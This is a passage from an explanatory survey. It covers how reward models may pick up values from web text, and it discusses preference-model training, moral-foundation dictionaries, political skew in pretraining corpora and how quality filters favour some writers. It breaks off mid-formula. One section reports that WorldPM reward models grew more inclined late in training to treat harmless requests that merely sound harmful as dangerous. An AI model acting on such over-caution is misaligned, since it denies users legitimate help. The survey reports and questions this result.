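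The voters also preferred longer answers, but length was less strongly linked to winning in their votes than in the model's predictions. So the model at first exaggerated a modest tendency in the data, and it needed millions of pairs to reduce the exaggeration. A reward model trained on few pairs could presumably exaggerate voters' moral or political tendencies in the same way, although nobody has tested this for anything except style.

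WorldPM's safety results are more relevant to values. With more training, the models got better at judging responses to truly harmful requests until their accuracy levelled off. Late in training, they got worse at judging responses to requests that only sound harmful, because they became more inclined to treat such requests as dangerous. Wang and colleagues suggest that this caution may be justified, since an innocent question about weapons in a game could draw out information that applies to real ones. They don't explain why votes on Stack Exchange would teach it. Without a training run on data from another forum, we can't tell whether the caution came from something the voters liked or would have resulted from any long training on comparisons.

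WorldPM was meant as a starting point for training on preference labels, and it helped most when labels were scarce. For the 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on about 7,000 labelled pairs, starting from WorldPM raised agreement with Chatbot Arena votes from 63.3% to 64.9%. With about 800,000 pairs, it raised agreement only from 66.2% to 66.8%.

### Text that nobody voted on

Fan and colleagues trained reward models without any voters, teaching them to score true continuations above mismatched ones, a method they call reward-based scaling. They joined mathematical web pages into one long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each chunk served as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the response.

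In a batch of 32 chunks, the reward model scores every opening with every continuation, giving a 32 × 32 grid of scores. The 32 scores on the diagonal are for true continuations, and the other 992 are for mismatched ones. For each opening, the Bradley–Terry loss compares the true continuation with the 31 others, and training lowers the average loss over all 992 comparisons. The loss for a comparison is 0.69 if the model gives both passages the same score, and 0.13 if the true continuation scores 2 points higher. The researchers also add a penalty on large scores, which they call centering.

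The 11 million training tokens make roughly 7,200 chunks and, with batches of 32, about 220,000 comparisons. Fan and colleagues varied the training setup on a Llama model with 3 billion weights and tested each version on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. They reported each version's gain in percentage points over the same network with its untrained head.

| Version | Mathematics | Safety | Other subsets | Overall |
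|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipe (batches of 32) | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Splits only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No centering | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

Larger batches help because the number of comparisons grows almost with the square of the batch size, from 56 in a batch of 8 to 992 in a batch of 32. Splitting in mid-sentence helps because many chunks in a batch then come from the same page, and the model has to work out which passage follows from which. When the researchers split only at sentence boundaries, they had to discard many passages, which left batches full of unrelated text. This made the task easier, because a model can reject a passage about triangles after an opening about probability without understanding either.

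Centering made little difference to the benchmark results, but it mattered when the reward model had to choose the best of several answers to school mathematics problems. Without centering, the model's choices got worse as the number of candidates grew, and eventually became worse than random selection. A few wildly high scores are harmless when the model compares two answers, but with 32 candidates, an answer with one of those scores is likely to be chosen.

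These gains are best cases, because Fan and colleagues report the peak of each curve. In the row for splits between sentences, every subset gained more than the overall score, which is possible only if the subsets peaked at different points in training. The scores also started near chance. Five untrained heads averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, where guessing among four answers would give 25%. The trained model reached 36.2%, while a Skywork model of the same size and family, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 74.7%. Safety gained more with batches of 16 than with batches of 32, which suggests that a difference of two or three points on that subset may well be noise.

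Fan and colleagues built a reward model on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained it on web text, and used it to train a 3-billion-weight Llama model on competition mathematics. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. When they repeated this with an untrained, random head, accuracy still rose to 39.9%, so 13.1 of the 15.2 points didn't depend on the web text. A random head may still give similar scores to similar answers, and rewarding almost any consistent pattern may be enough to teach a small model to finish its answers in the expected form. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the web text accounted for a larger share of the gain, but accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 42.8% with the random head and 43.7% with the trained one.

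The trained reward model beat the untrained one in every setting Fan and colleagues tested. But for the smaller Llama model on competition mathematics, the learned signal accounted for less than half of the improvement, which doesn't support their conclusion that it drives the improvement.

### What a true continuation rewards

Li and colleagues, whose work on image captions uses a similar method, worked out what such comparisons teach in the ideal case. Their argument applies to continuations too. Take an opening x and two passages y and z. Let p(y | x) be the probability that y follows x, and p(y) the probability of drawing y at random from all continuations. The pair "y preferred, z rejected" turns up with probability p(y | x) p(z), and the reverse pair with probability p(z | x) p(y). The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted preferences match these frequencies, which requires

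r(y) − r(z) = log [p(y | x) / p(y)] − log [p(z | x) / p(z)].

The ideal reward is therefore log [p(y | x) / p(y)], plus a constant that depends only on the opening. It measures how much more likely a passage becomes given the opening. Dividing by p(y) removes the advantage that the endogenous reward gives to text that is common overall.

It also removes most of what one might call a value. Suppose an opening comes from a page that argues for harsher prison sentences. Passages in favour of harsh sentencing make up 2% of the continuations of such openings but 0.5% of all continuations, so they get a reward of log 4, or 1.39. Passages against harsh sentencing have the opposite frequencies and get −1.39. After an opening from a page that argues for leniency, the two rewards are swapped. A perfectly trained model would reward whichever position the opening argued for, and would have no consistent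 preference across prompts.

Real training differs from this ideal. Many rejected passages come from the same page as the true one and probably share its stance, so stance is little help in telling them apart. Also, 11 million tokens are far too few to erase what the network learned in pretraining. If a reward model trained this way favours leniency on every kind of prompt, the base model is a more likely source than the continuation objective.

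### Altered captions

A reward model trained to compare texts with altered copies of themselves can learn to prefer accuracy even from data with many errors, provided that writers are right more often than wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which each caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and a fraction η of web captions are correct regardless of topic. If the rejected captions come from other images, the ideal reward depends only on the match between topic and image. If each rejected caption is instead a copy with its correctness reversed, the ideal reward is higher for the correct version by log [η / (1 − η)]. With 80% of captions correct, the gap is log 4 = 1.39.

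The experiments agreed with the theory. A 2-billion-weight model trained in full on captions from other images distinguished true from mismatched captions 99% of the time, but it scored 55.9% on a standard benchmark, slightly below the same model without such training. Training on altered captions raised the score to 58.2%.

Training on altered captions also taught the small scoring heads to separate truth from familiar wording, at least in the smallest model. When an edit left a caption true, the 2-billion-weight model's head scored the original higher 51% of the time, about as often as it should when both captions are true. A judge based on the caption's log-probability did so 91% of the time.

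Li and colleagues sorted their altered captions by how much each edit reduced the caption's fit to its image, as measured by an older network called CLIP. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored almost the same on the main benchmark, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On a different benchmark, the large-drop head judged hallucinations correctly 78.4% of the time, against 72.0% for the small-drop head, but it did worse on reasoning questions, with 56.8% against 63.4%.

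The split was partly accidental because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption. In 43% of the pairs the edit came after that point, so the quarter with the smallest drop consisted largely of edits near the end of long captions. But even this unplanned difference produced two rewards that were indistinguishable on the main benchmark.

Researchers could in principle apply the same approach to values, for example by changing "brave" to "reckless" in sentences from the web and training a head to prefer the originals. By the formula above, the head would learn to favour whichever word writers use more often in that setting, by a margin that depends on how much more often they use it. The edits in the caption study changed colours, numbers, sizes and positions, or rearranged and replaced parts of the text, but none was designed to change a moral judgment.

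Li and colleagues also tried treating a human caption as better than an AI system's caption for the same image. The resulting head scored 36% on the benchmark, below the 50% expected from guessing, and picked captions with more hallucinations than random selection did. It had learned to recognise human authorship, which doesn't help when both captions come from AI systems. Askell and colleagues had done something similar with Reddit comments, replacing the less popular comment in each pair with one written by a language model. This helped on two tasks that contained machine-written text, but gave mixed results on the moral questions, which contained none.

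### GRAM and POLAR

Two other methods from 2025 train reward models on unlabelled text, although neither learns from what web writers approve of. *GRAM* describes a reward model that keeps its language-model output instead of replacing it with a scalar head. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to a prompt, with no indication of which is better, and then learns from preference labels to identify the better one. The unlabelled stage trains the model only to predict responses, so any ranking of them has to come from the labels or from the base model.

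*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* introduces POLAR, a reward model that learns to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. It is trained to score a pair of responses higher when they did. Developers then fine-tune it on human rankings and give it a reference answer alongside each answer it scores. POLAR gives higher scores to answers that are closer to the reference, so the values it rewards should depend heavily on who wrote the reference.

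### From benchmark gains to values

Fan and colleagues suggest that large text corpora may already contain much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences. This is plausible for competence, but the 5.4-point gain in accuracy on the safety subset doesn't show that web text also supplies moral supervision. The training text was mathematical, and pages about triangles and Taylor series contain next to nothing about which requests an assistant should refuse, so the gain must have another source. The model may have become better at noticing whether a response fits its prompt, which would help on almost any benchmark. Or training may have given the randomly initialized head a sensible direction, bringing out distinctions between safe and dangerous answers that the Llama network had already learned. In that case, the preference for safe answers comes from the base model.

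Fan and colleagues also tested their reward models on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, some of them hateful. A language model gave several yes-or-no answers on whether each statement was hateful, and the reward model picked one. The larger reward model often picked an answer that matched the dataset's label. This test measures whether a reward model can recognise a correct judgement about hate speech. A reward model could do this perfectly and still give high scores to hateful answers when a user asks for them.

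The caption study gives a clearer example of a safety score that does not measure values. In the safety and bias column of its main benchmark, the head on the 2-billion-weight network scored 99.8%, while the same method on an 8-billion-weight network scored 18.7%. These scores reflected length, which lowers scores from the smaller model's head and raises scores from the larger one's. They do not show that the smaller model was almost flawless or that the larger one consistently preferred unsafe or biased answers. Li and colleagues state that their method does not establish any capability in safety or fairness.

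None of these four studies measured which moral or social values a reward model learns from web text. Askell and colleagues tested moral judgments only after training on moral labels. Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues tested safety, which involves both knowing what is dangerous and being willing to refuse. Li and colleagues' safety figures reflect length. WorldPM's late rise in caution about harmless requests is the closest result to a change in values, but its cause is unknown.

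The forum comparison in the WorldPM study would have been a good way to test whether values can pass from votes on the web into a reward model. It used one base model and equal numbers of pairs from three communities whose voters may well disagree about what deserves praise. Wang and colleagues could have given the three reward models the same prompts, with answers of equal length and quality that differed only in the value they expressed. If the Reddit model had consistently favoured different values from the Stack Exchange model, that would have been direct evidence that votes can pass on values. It still wouldn't have settled whether values also pass through ordinary next-token training, which involves no votes and about a thousand times as much text.

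## What does web text praise and condemn?

To trace a reward model's values to web text, researchers first have to identify the values the text expresses. A pretraining corpus is far too large to read, so they count words from prepared lists, train classifiers on passages that people have labelled, or measure which words occur in similar contexts. These methods can often detect that a text is about cruelty or loyalty, but are much worse at detecting whether the writer is for or against it.

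### Dictionaries of moral words

A moral-language dictionary sorts words by the value they express. A program counts a text's words in each category and usually divides by the length of the text. The best-known dictionary is the Moral Foundations Dictionary (MFD) of 2009, which covers the five moral foundations, from care to sanctity. Psychologists chose its words by hand, partly from thesauruses, and used it to compare Unitarian and Baptist sermons (Hopp, Fisher and colleagues, 2021, *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*). Each foundation has one list of virtue words and one of vice words, such as "compassion" and "brutality" for care (*Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*). The original MFD has 156 whole words and 168 stems, which match any word that begins with them (*Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*).

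The second version, MFD 2.0, raised the average list length from about 32 words to about 210. Its makers chose some words themselves, then added others that occur in similar contexts. To test the new lists, they asked more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to write short essays, each on the theme of one list, and checked whether each essay contained more words from its own list than from the others. The new lists did better on average than the old ones, according to the software company Provalis Research's page on the dictionary, *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 (Free)*. The test shows that the lists can identify an essay's topic, but it didn't measure the writers' own values.

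Hopp and colleagues doubted that a few experts could anticipate what strikes ordinary readers as moral. For the extended version (eMFD), they recruited 854 Americans online, gave each person one foundation per news article and asked them to highlight the passages that reflected it. A word's weight for a foundation is

weight = times highlighted for that foundation / times seen by people looking for that foundation.

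If people looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care weight is 0.8. The dictionary has 3,270 words, each with five weights and five scores for how positive or negative the highlighted passages were. On 1,985 unannotated articles, it gave the right-wing site Breitbart higher scores for loyalty and authority and the left-wing Huffington Post higher scores for care and fairness. However, Hopp and colleagues had left out every article without a word from the original MFD, so the new dictionary was based only on text that they would already have identified as moral using the old one.

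The three dictionaries have few words in common. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, found that MFD and MFD 2.0 share only 281 words, less than half of the smaller list, and that 89.5% of the eMFD's words are in neither. They also found that MFD 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so a family story's moral score can depend on which parent is in it.

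The dictionary of agency and communion words that Christian and colleagues applied to reward scores comes from *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019), which tested it in four studies. The word lists overlapped with related categories in an established word-counting program but hardly at all with unrelated ones, and they agreed with people's ratings. Job advertisements for male-dominated occupations contained more agency words than communion words, while those for female-dominated occupations contained more communion words.

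### An invented count

Suppose one corpus contains 2 million tokens from an advice forum and another contains 5 million tokens of local news. (The numbers are invented.) A program finds 6,400 care words and 1,800 authority words in the forum, and 7,500 care words and 12,000 authority words in the news. Per million tokens, the forum has 3,200 care words and 900 authority words, while the news has 1,500 and 2,400. It looks as though the forum's writers value care and the news writers value authority.

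Someone then reads the care matches and sorts them by hand.

| Care words per million tokens | Forum | News |
|---|---|---|
| All matches | 3,200 | 1,500 |
| Unrelated words, such as "career" for the stem care* | 100 | 200 |
| Negated ("he never cared") | 1,300 | 80 |
| Ironic ("how kind of him to forget my birthday") | 500 | 20 |
| Sincere descriptions of somebody as caring | 1,300 | 1,200 |

The gap has shrunk from 1,700 words per million to 100, but the smaller figure isn't necessarily the better one. A person who complains that her husband never cared how she felt evidently thinks husbands should care. A count of how often people praise somebody as caring should leave out negated matches, but a count meant to measure what the forum's users value should probably include them. Because the dictionary doesn't separate the two kinds of match, it isn't enough on its own for either purpose.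 The authority count has a similar problem, because local news mentions police chiefs and court orders whether or not the reporter respects them.

Stems cause a cruder error. The agency dictionary includes win*, which is meant to catch "winner" and "winning" but also matches "winter", "window" and "wine". A corpus with many weather reports would therefore score too high on agency. When Christian and colleagues tried to complete the stems automatically, they got "winter" and "wing", and "compass" along with "compassionate", so they wrote out a list of 963 plausible words by hand instead. They used the list to score one-word answers rather than running text, so negation and irony were much less of a problem.

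### Agreement with human readers

Nguyen and colleagues compared dictionaries with Mformer, a set of five classifiers trained on about 87,000 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments labelled by people. They measured how often each method scored a random text that contained a moral foundation higher than a random one that did not. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Mformer was right 83% to 85% of the time, depending on the foundation, and the dictionaries did clearly worse. On news sentences alone, Mformer was right 71% to 75% of the time.

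The choice of method can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study applied MFD 2.0 to AmItheAsshole posts about family and marriage, and every foundation except fairness seemed to matter. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out.

Human readers also disagree with one another. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues had at least three trained students label each of 16,123 comments from 12 forums. The students' agreement beyond chance was mostly low, but it was medium to high on a measure that adjusts for how rare moral comments are. The best classifier trained on the majority's labels had an F1 score (1 means it finds every case with no false alarms) of 0.62 for care, 0.40 for authority and 0.37 for proportionality, the idea that people should get what they earn.

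Classifiers also do worse on sites they weren't trained on. A model trained on tweets scored 0.75 for care on other tweets but 0.43 on Reddit comments. Skórski (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that general-purpose language models used for labelling miss a lot of moral content that specially trained classifiers detect. Trager and colleagues got similar results with two smaller models.

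An imperfect classifier can also make two corpora look more alike than they are. Suppose it finds a share t of the sentences that express a value and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. If the true share in a corpus is p, the classifier reports

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

If a classifier has the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f on two corpora, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by t − f. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) gives an example with t = 0.50 and f = 0.05, in which a real gap of 8 percentage points is measured as 3.6.

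This calculation assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both corpora, which is often false. Yeste and Rosso checked classifiers against expert labels on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. According to the experts, manifestos appealed to excitement and novelty more often than news did, by 4.8 points. The best language model they tested, Google's Gemma-2-9B, found these appeals 3.2 points more often in news. The total number of values their main classifier found also depended on an arbitrary setting, the cut-off for counting a sentence. The total was 39% too low with the default cut-off and 28% too high with the one that gave the best benchmark score.

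Comparisons between languages are even harder. Yeste and Rosso used documents in nine languages, each with its own team of annotators. The teams found a value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the English and French ones. Nobody can say how much of this gap comes from the texts and how much from the teams' habits. Dictionaries have a similar weakness. The Japanese version of the MFD has 718 terms, and *Appraisal of the Fairness Moral Foundation Predicts the Language Use*, a study of Japanese Twitter users, warns that differences from English may reflect the connotations of particular words rather than the two cultures.

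In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), Skórski translated about 50,000 labelled posts from English into Polish and trained the same kind of classifier on both versions. On the measure Nguyen and colleagues used, the Polish classifiers typically did only one or two points worse. This shows that the moral content of American posts survives translation into Polish, but not that Polish writers express their own morals in the same way.

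### Which words keep company

Word-embedding association tests need no labelled passages. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word occurs, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones, the association is

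s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B).

To compare two groups of words X and Y, such as flowers and insects, researchers calculate

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

If flowers average 0.2, insects average −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, then d = 1.5.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced this test in 2017, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Using embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, they got a d of 1.50 for flowers and insects. Names common among white Americans were also closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, so the embeddings had learned a racial prejudice from text statistics in the same way as a harmless preference.

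Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues extended the idea to actions in 2019. They represented questions such as "Should I kill people?" as lists of numbers and measured whether each question was closer to a yes or a no answer. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found a direction in the language model BERT that ordered phrases roughly by how acceptable people rate the actions they describe. These studies were early demonstrations that models can recover moral judgments from text without anyone programming them in.

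An association that is clear across a group of words can still be of little use for judging a single text. Nguyen and colleagues scored passages by how close the words in them were to a few typical words for each moral foundation, and this method did only slightly better than guessing. Association tests also compare words across an entire corpus, so they average the views of everyone who wrote it.

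### Common values on Reddit, in tweets and in the news

The broadest finding is that evaluative language leans positive. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015), Dodds and colleagues had people rate the happiness of the most common words in ten languages, drawn from sources including books, news, social media and web pages. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every source. But the ratings reflect pleasantness more than moral approval, since words like "birthday" and "food" also count as positive.

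The table gives a rough comparison of how common each moral foundation is in the data behind Mformer. It shows the percentage of texts in which at least one annotator found each foundation.

| Foundation | Tweets | News sentences | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40.6 | 24.8 | 26.5 |
| Fairness | 35.9 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Authority | 33.4 | 24.9 | 19.2 |
| Loyalty | 31.1 | 24.4 | 11.1 |
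| Sanctity | 22.3 | 19.9 | 9.8 |

Care and fairness are the most common moral foundations in tweets and on Reddit, and sanctity is the least common everywhere. The nearly equal shares in the news may largely result from how Hopp and colleagues had these articles annotated. Each annotator looked for one randomly assigned foundation at a time, and someone told to look for loyalty, for example, will probably find some. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) instead used a list of 54 values, and found "Be just" and "Be helpful" among the most common in the news.

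None of these samples represents the web. The tweets were about topics such as Black Lives Matter and Hurricane Sandy. Trager and colleagues drew half of their Reddit comments from the 5% with the most moral language, because random sampling would have found too little of it. Even so, by majority vote of the annotators, 63% of the comments had no moral content. Care appeared in about 13% and purity, their name for sanctity, in 2%.

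Topic seems to matter more than the website. For the same tweets, Skórski lists care in 61% of those about Hurricane Sandy but in less than 12% of those from a collection of hate speech. Sanctity appears in 53% of tweets about the MeToo movement and 9% of those about the 2015 unrest in Baltimore. On Reddit, Trager and colleagues' figures for care work out to 31% in relationship_advice and 1.5% in nostalgia. A developer who adds or removes one kind of page could therefore change a corpus's moral vocabulary considerably without intending to.

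### Politics in open pretraining corpora

Few researchers have audited what pretraining corpora praise and condemn. Measurements of moral foundations in large open collections such as Dolma and FineWeb are hard to find, but there is a detailed study of politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three open models, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They had two language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting unpolitical documents as neutral.

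| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining, Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining, Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining, Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining, Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (fine-tuning, Olmo 3) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data (Olmo 3) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

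Every collection contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The data used after pretraining contain less political content, but that content skews left much more heavily, so a reward model's left-leaning politics may not come from the web.

The ratios are uncertain because the sorting method makes mistakes. In a test on news articles, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true ratios are higher. Mistakes on neutral pages could matter more. About 94% of the Dolma 3 sample counted as neutral, and if the method had wrongly marked just 2% of neutral pages as left-leaning, those errors would make up about half of the left-leaning total. Ceron and colleagues also tested the method on web documents, but they report scores only for left- and right-leaning ones, which don't measure how often it mislabels neutral pages.

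The researchers then counted the documents in favour of (S) and against (O) each of eight policy issues, such as environmental protection or restrictions on migration, and scored each issue as (S − O) / (S + O). With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 0.5. They also gave the models statements from European voting-advice websites and measured how consistently the models agreed or disagreed. The documents' scores correlated strongly with the models' positions across the eight issues (r = 0.88).

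This is the best available evidence that the opinions in a corpus match those of the model trained on it, but it doesn't show that the corpus caused them. The pretraining corpora took very similar positions on all eight issues, so most of the correlation must come from differences between issues, not between corpora. If most writers in every corpus favour environmental protection, any model trained on ordinary text will probably favour it too, and the comparison can't show what effect a different corpus would have had. The corpora may also differ more than they seem to, since classifier errors tend to shrink the measured differences.

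Tracing individual answers back to the training text has similar limits. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for documents that matched its moral answers. For questions in English, more than 90% of the matches came from a single web crawl. But that crawl also supplied the vast majority of the model's pretraining text, so we would expect a similar figure even if the crawl had no special importance for morals.

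### Mentioned or approved of

Even if a perfect count showed that a corpus mentions loyalty twice as often as freedom, the people who wrote it might not value loyalty more, partly because people write about what is unusual. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme found that "murdered" appears several times as often as "blinked" in a huge collection of web text, although people blink thousands of times a day. People presumably also write less about honest colleagues and faithful husbands than about dishonest and unfaithful ones.

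People also have to name what they condemn. Campaigners against torture use the word "torture" more than almost anybody else. Most measures of moral foundations deliberately count violations along with virtues, so a high score for authority can mean respect for authority or contempt for it. In Nguyen and colleagues' test data, the tweet that Mformer scored highest for authority came from a supporter of civil disobedience. The Reddit labels show the same difficulty on a larger scale. Psychologists find that American conservatives value authority more than liberals do, yet the students marked authority in about 9% of comments on both the conservative forum and the general politics forum.

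Writers, especially journalists, also quote views they may not share. The news sentence with Mformer's highest score for sanctity reports what a man said about the God-given purpose of sexuality. The journalist may well have disagreed with him, but the classifier doesn't distinguish the speaker's view from the writer's.

Some classifiers try to separate mention from approval. Borenstein and colleagues labelled more than six million Reddit posts for both the values they mention and the stance they take. *Whose Values?* (2025) cites their finding that a forum for vegans and one for opponents of the monarchy are both strongly negative about conformity. A dictionary-based word count would have shown only that both forums discuss conformity a lot. Word frequency is still some evidence of what people value. The study of Japanese Twitter users found that their moral vocabulary reflected their own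 moral concerns. But this evidence is weak and can point the wrong way for any particular value.

A language model predicts words from their context and doesn't learn from raw frequencies. If a corpus often mentions cruelty and nearly always condemns it, more mentions strengthen the model's prediction that people condemn it. In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues found that even an older text encoder treated killing people as objectionable and killing time as fine. A model that can use the words around "kill" in this way can presumably also use the cues that mark an accusation, a joke or a quotation.

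This reply convincingly explains how a model trained on many reports of murder can still predict that people disapprove of murder. But it doesn't help with text that lacks the necessary cues, such as sarcasm that only a forum's regular users would recognise. It also leaves open whose approval the model will predict, which depends on the prompt, as it did for the endogenous reward.

The reply also makes dictionary counts less useful for predicting a model's values. If models do separate praise from mention, the total number of times "love" and "freedom" occur in a corpus matters little. A model's answer to a question about the greatest thing in the world should depend more on how often writers use each word in sentences about the greatest thing in the world, and the audits described here didn't count that.

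## Whose judgments does web text carry, and do reward models share them?

A language model can learn that people condemn cruelty only because some of them said so in writing that a developer could collect. Most people's judgments never reach a training corpus. Someone has to be online and write in public, a crawler (a program that copies web pages) has to visit the site, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. Each step excludes some kinds of people more than others, so the writers in a corpus differ from the population. If reward models inherit values from web text, their scores might favour those writers' judgments.

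### From person to page

Modest differences at each step can multiply into a large one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two groups are the same size. In the first, 90% of people are online, 10% of those write one public page each, a crawler reaches half of the pages, and a filter keeps 60% of those. In the second, the figures are 70%, 5%, 40% and 40%. The first group contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027 pages per person and the second 0.0056. The first group ends up with almost five times as many pages, though no single step favours it by more than two to one.

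*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews who writes the sources that developers have relied on most. A fairly small number of people write most of Wikipedia, and people from rural areas are less likely to edit it. About nine in ten editors who answered the Wikimedia Foundation's 2011 survey were men. The ten people mentioned most often in English Wikipedia include seven American presidents and only one woman, Queen Victoria. Racial minorities are also underrepresented in news. In 2018, they made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff.

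Forums are no more representative. As of 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. Stack Overflow is the largest Stack Exchange site, and more than nine in ten respondents to its 2022 developer survey were men. The people who write and vote most on these sites may differ from the users and volunteers counted in these surveys.

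Most web text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A little under half of its pages are in English, though roughly one person in five speaks the language. For GPT-2, OpenAI instead collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users unknowingly chose the corpus. In an open copy of that collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top.

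### What a filter keeps

Reddit's users also influenced GPT-3. To filter Common Crawl for the model in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish text it considered good (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) from random web pages. It then favoured pages that resembled the good text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, and their copy classified held-out text correctly 92% of the time.

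The researchers tested the filter on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are useful for this test because they are all the same kind of publication, and researchers can match each school's address to census data. The filter gave each article a probability of being high quality, and the researchers compared the schools' average scores.

Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher, as did larger schools. Each effect was small with the others held constant. A school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, and each doubling of local home values added about 1 point. Together, the effects can be larger. The regression predicts that a school in a county that is 60% rural, where a fifth of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000, would score 9.5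 points below an urban school where three fifths have degrees and homes cost $800,000. The rural share accounts for 4.1 points of that gap, education for 2.4 and home values for 3.0.

Together, the school and neighbourhood measures explained only 14% of the variance in schools' scores. Topic had much larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. In essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's score depended far more on the question answered than on the examiners' mark, and its correlation with that mark was just 0.12. The filter also scored unreliable news outlets as highly as reliable ones. It evidently measured resemblance to certain publications. Wealth and education probably mattered mostly because they affect what people write about and how.

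Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied a much broader sample of the web. They collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on a page, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, and ran another page from each site through ten filters. Some filters assessed quality and others identified English. For most filters, the researchers examined whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring tenth, and whose would be lost if a developer removed the bottom tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, each tenth would contain about 10% of every occupation's pages.

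| What the filter treats as good text | Most often in the top tenth | Most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (GPT-3) | Correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit (The Pile) | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites (the first LLaMA) | Correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia alone | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

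Pages by people in more prestigious occupations got slightly higher quality scores, but the scores depended more on which text a filter was trained to treat as good. A filter trained on pages that Reddit users had shared, for example, gave high scores to pages by people who write about software and games. The filters did not always favour the powerful. Nearly all of them scored individuals' pages higher than organisations' pages, even on the same topic, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

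Region mattered most for the filters that check for English. One such filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but full of names that the filter misclassified as foreign words. Lucy and colleagues had already discarded pages that a common language detector scored as less than 50% likely to be English, so the full loss is probably greater.

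Both audits cover older filters, which developers used up to 2023. Developers still filter for quality, as they did for Solar Open 2 in 2026. For FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus from 2024, the developers had a language model rate a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on the ratings. A filter for educational text may well favour teachers over game developers, but neither audit can show whether it does. A filter trained on a language model's ratings also adds that model's judgment of what is worth reading to the judgments of the people who wrote the text.

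Neither audit measured what the writers believed. The closest evidence is that school newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher, before any adjustment for wealth or education. Tests on reward models are needed to show whether a corpus with too many correspondents and too few home inspectors produces a reward model with different values.

### Agreement with demographic groups

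Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers of American survey respondents. (Elle, a computer scientist at Oxford, publishes under a single name.) The main dataset had 493 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then turned the scores into shares that add up to one:

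share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / Σ exp(r(c′)),

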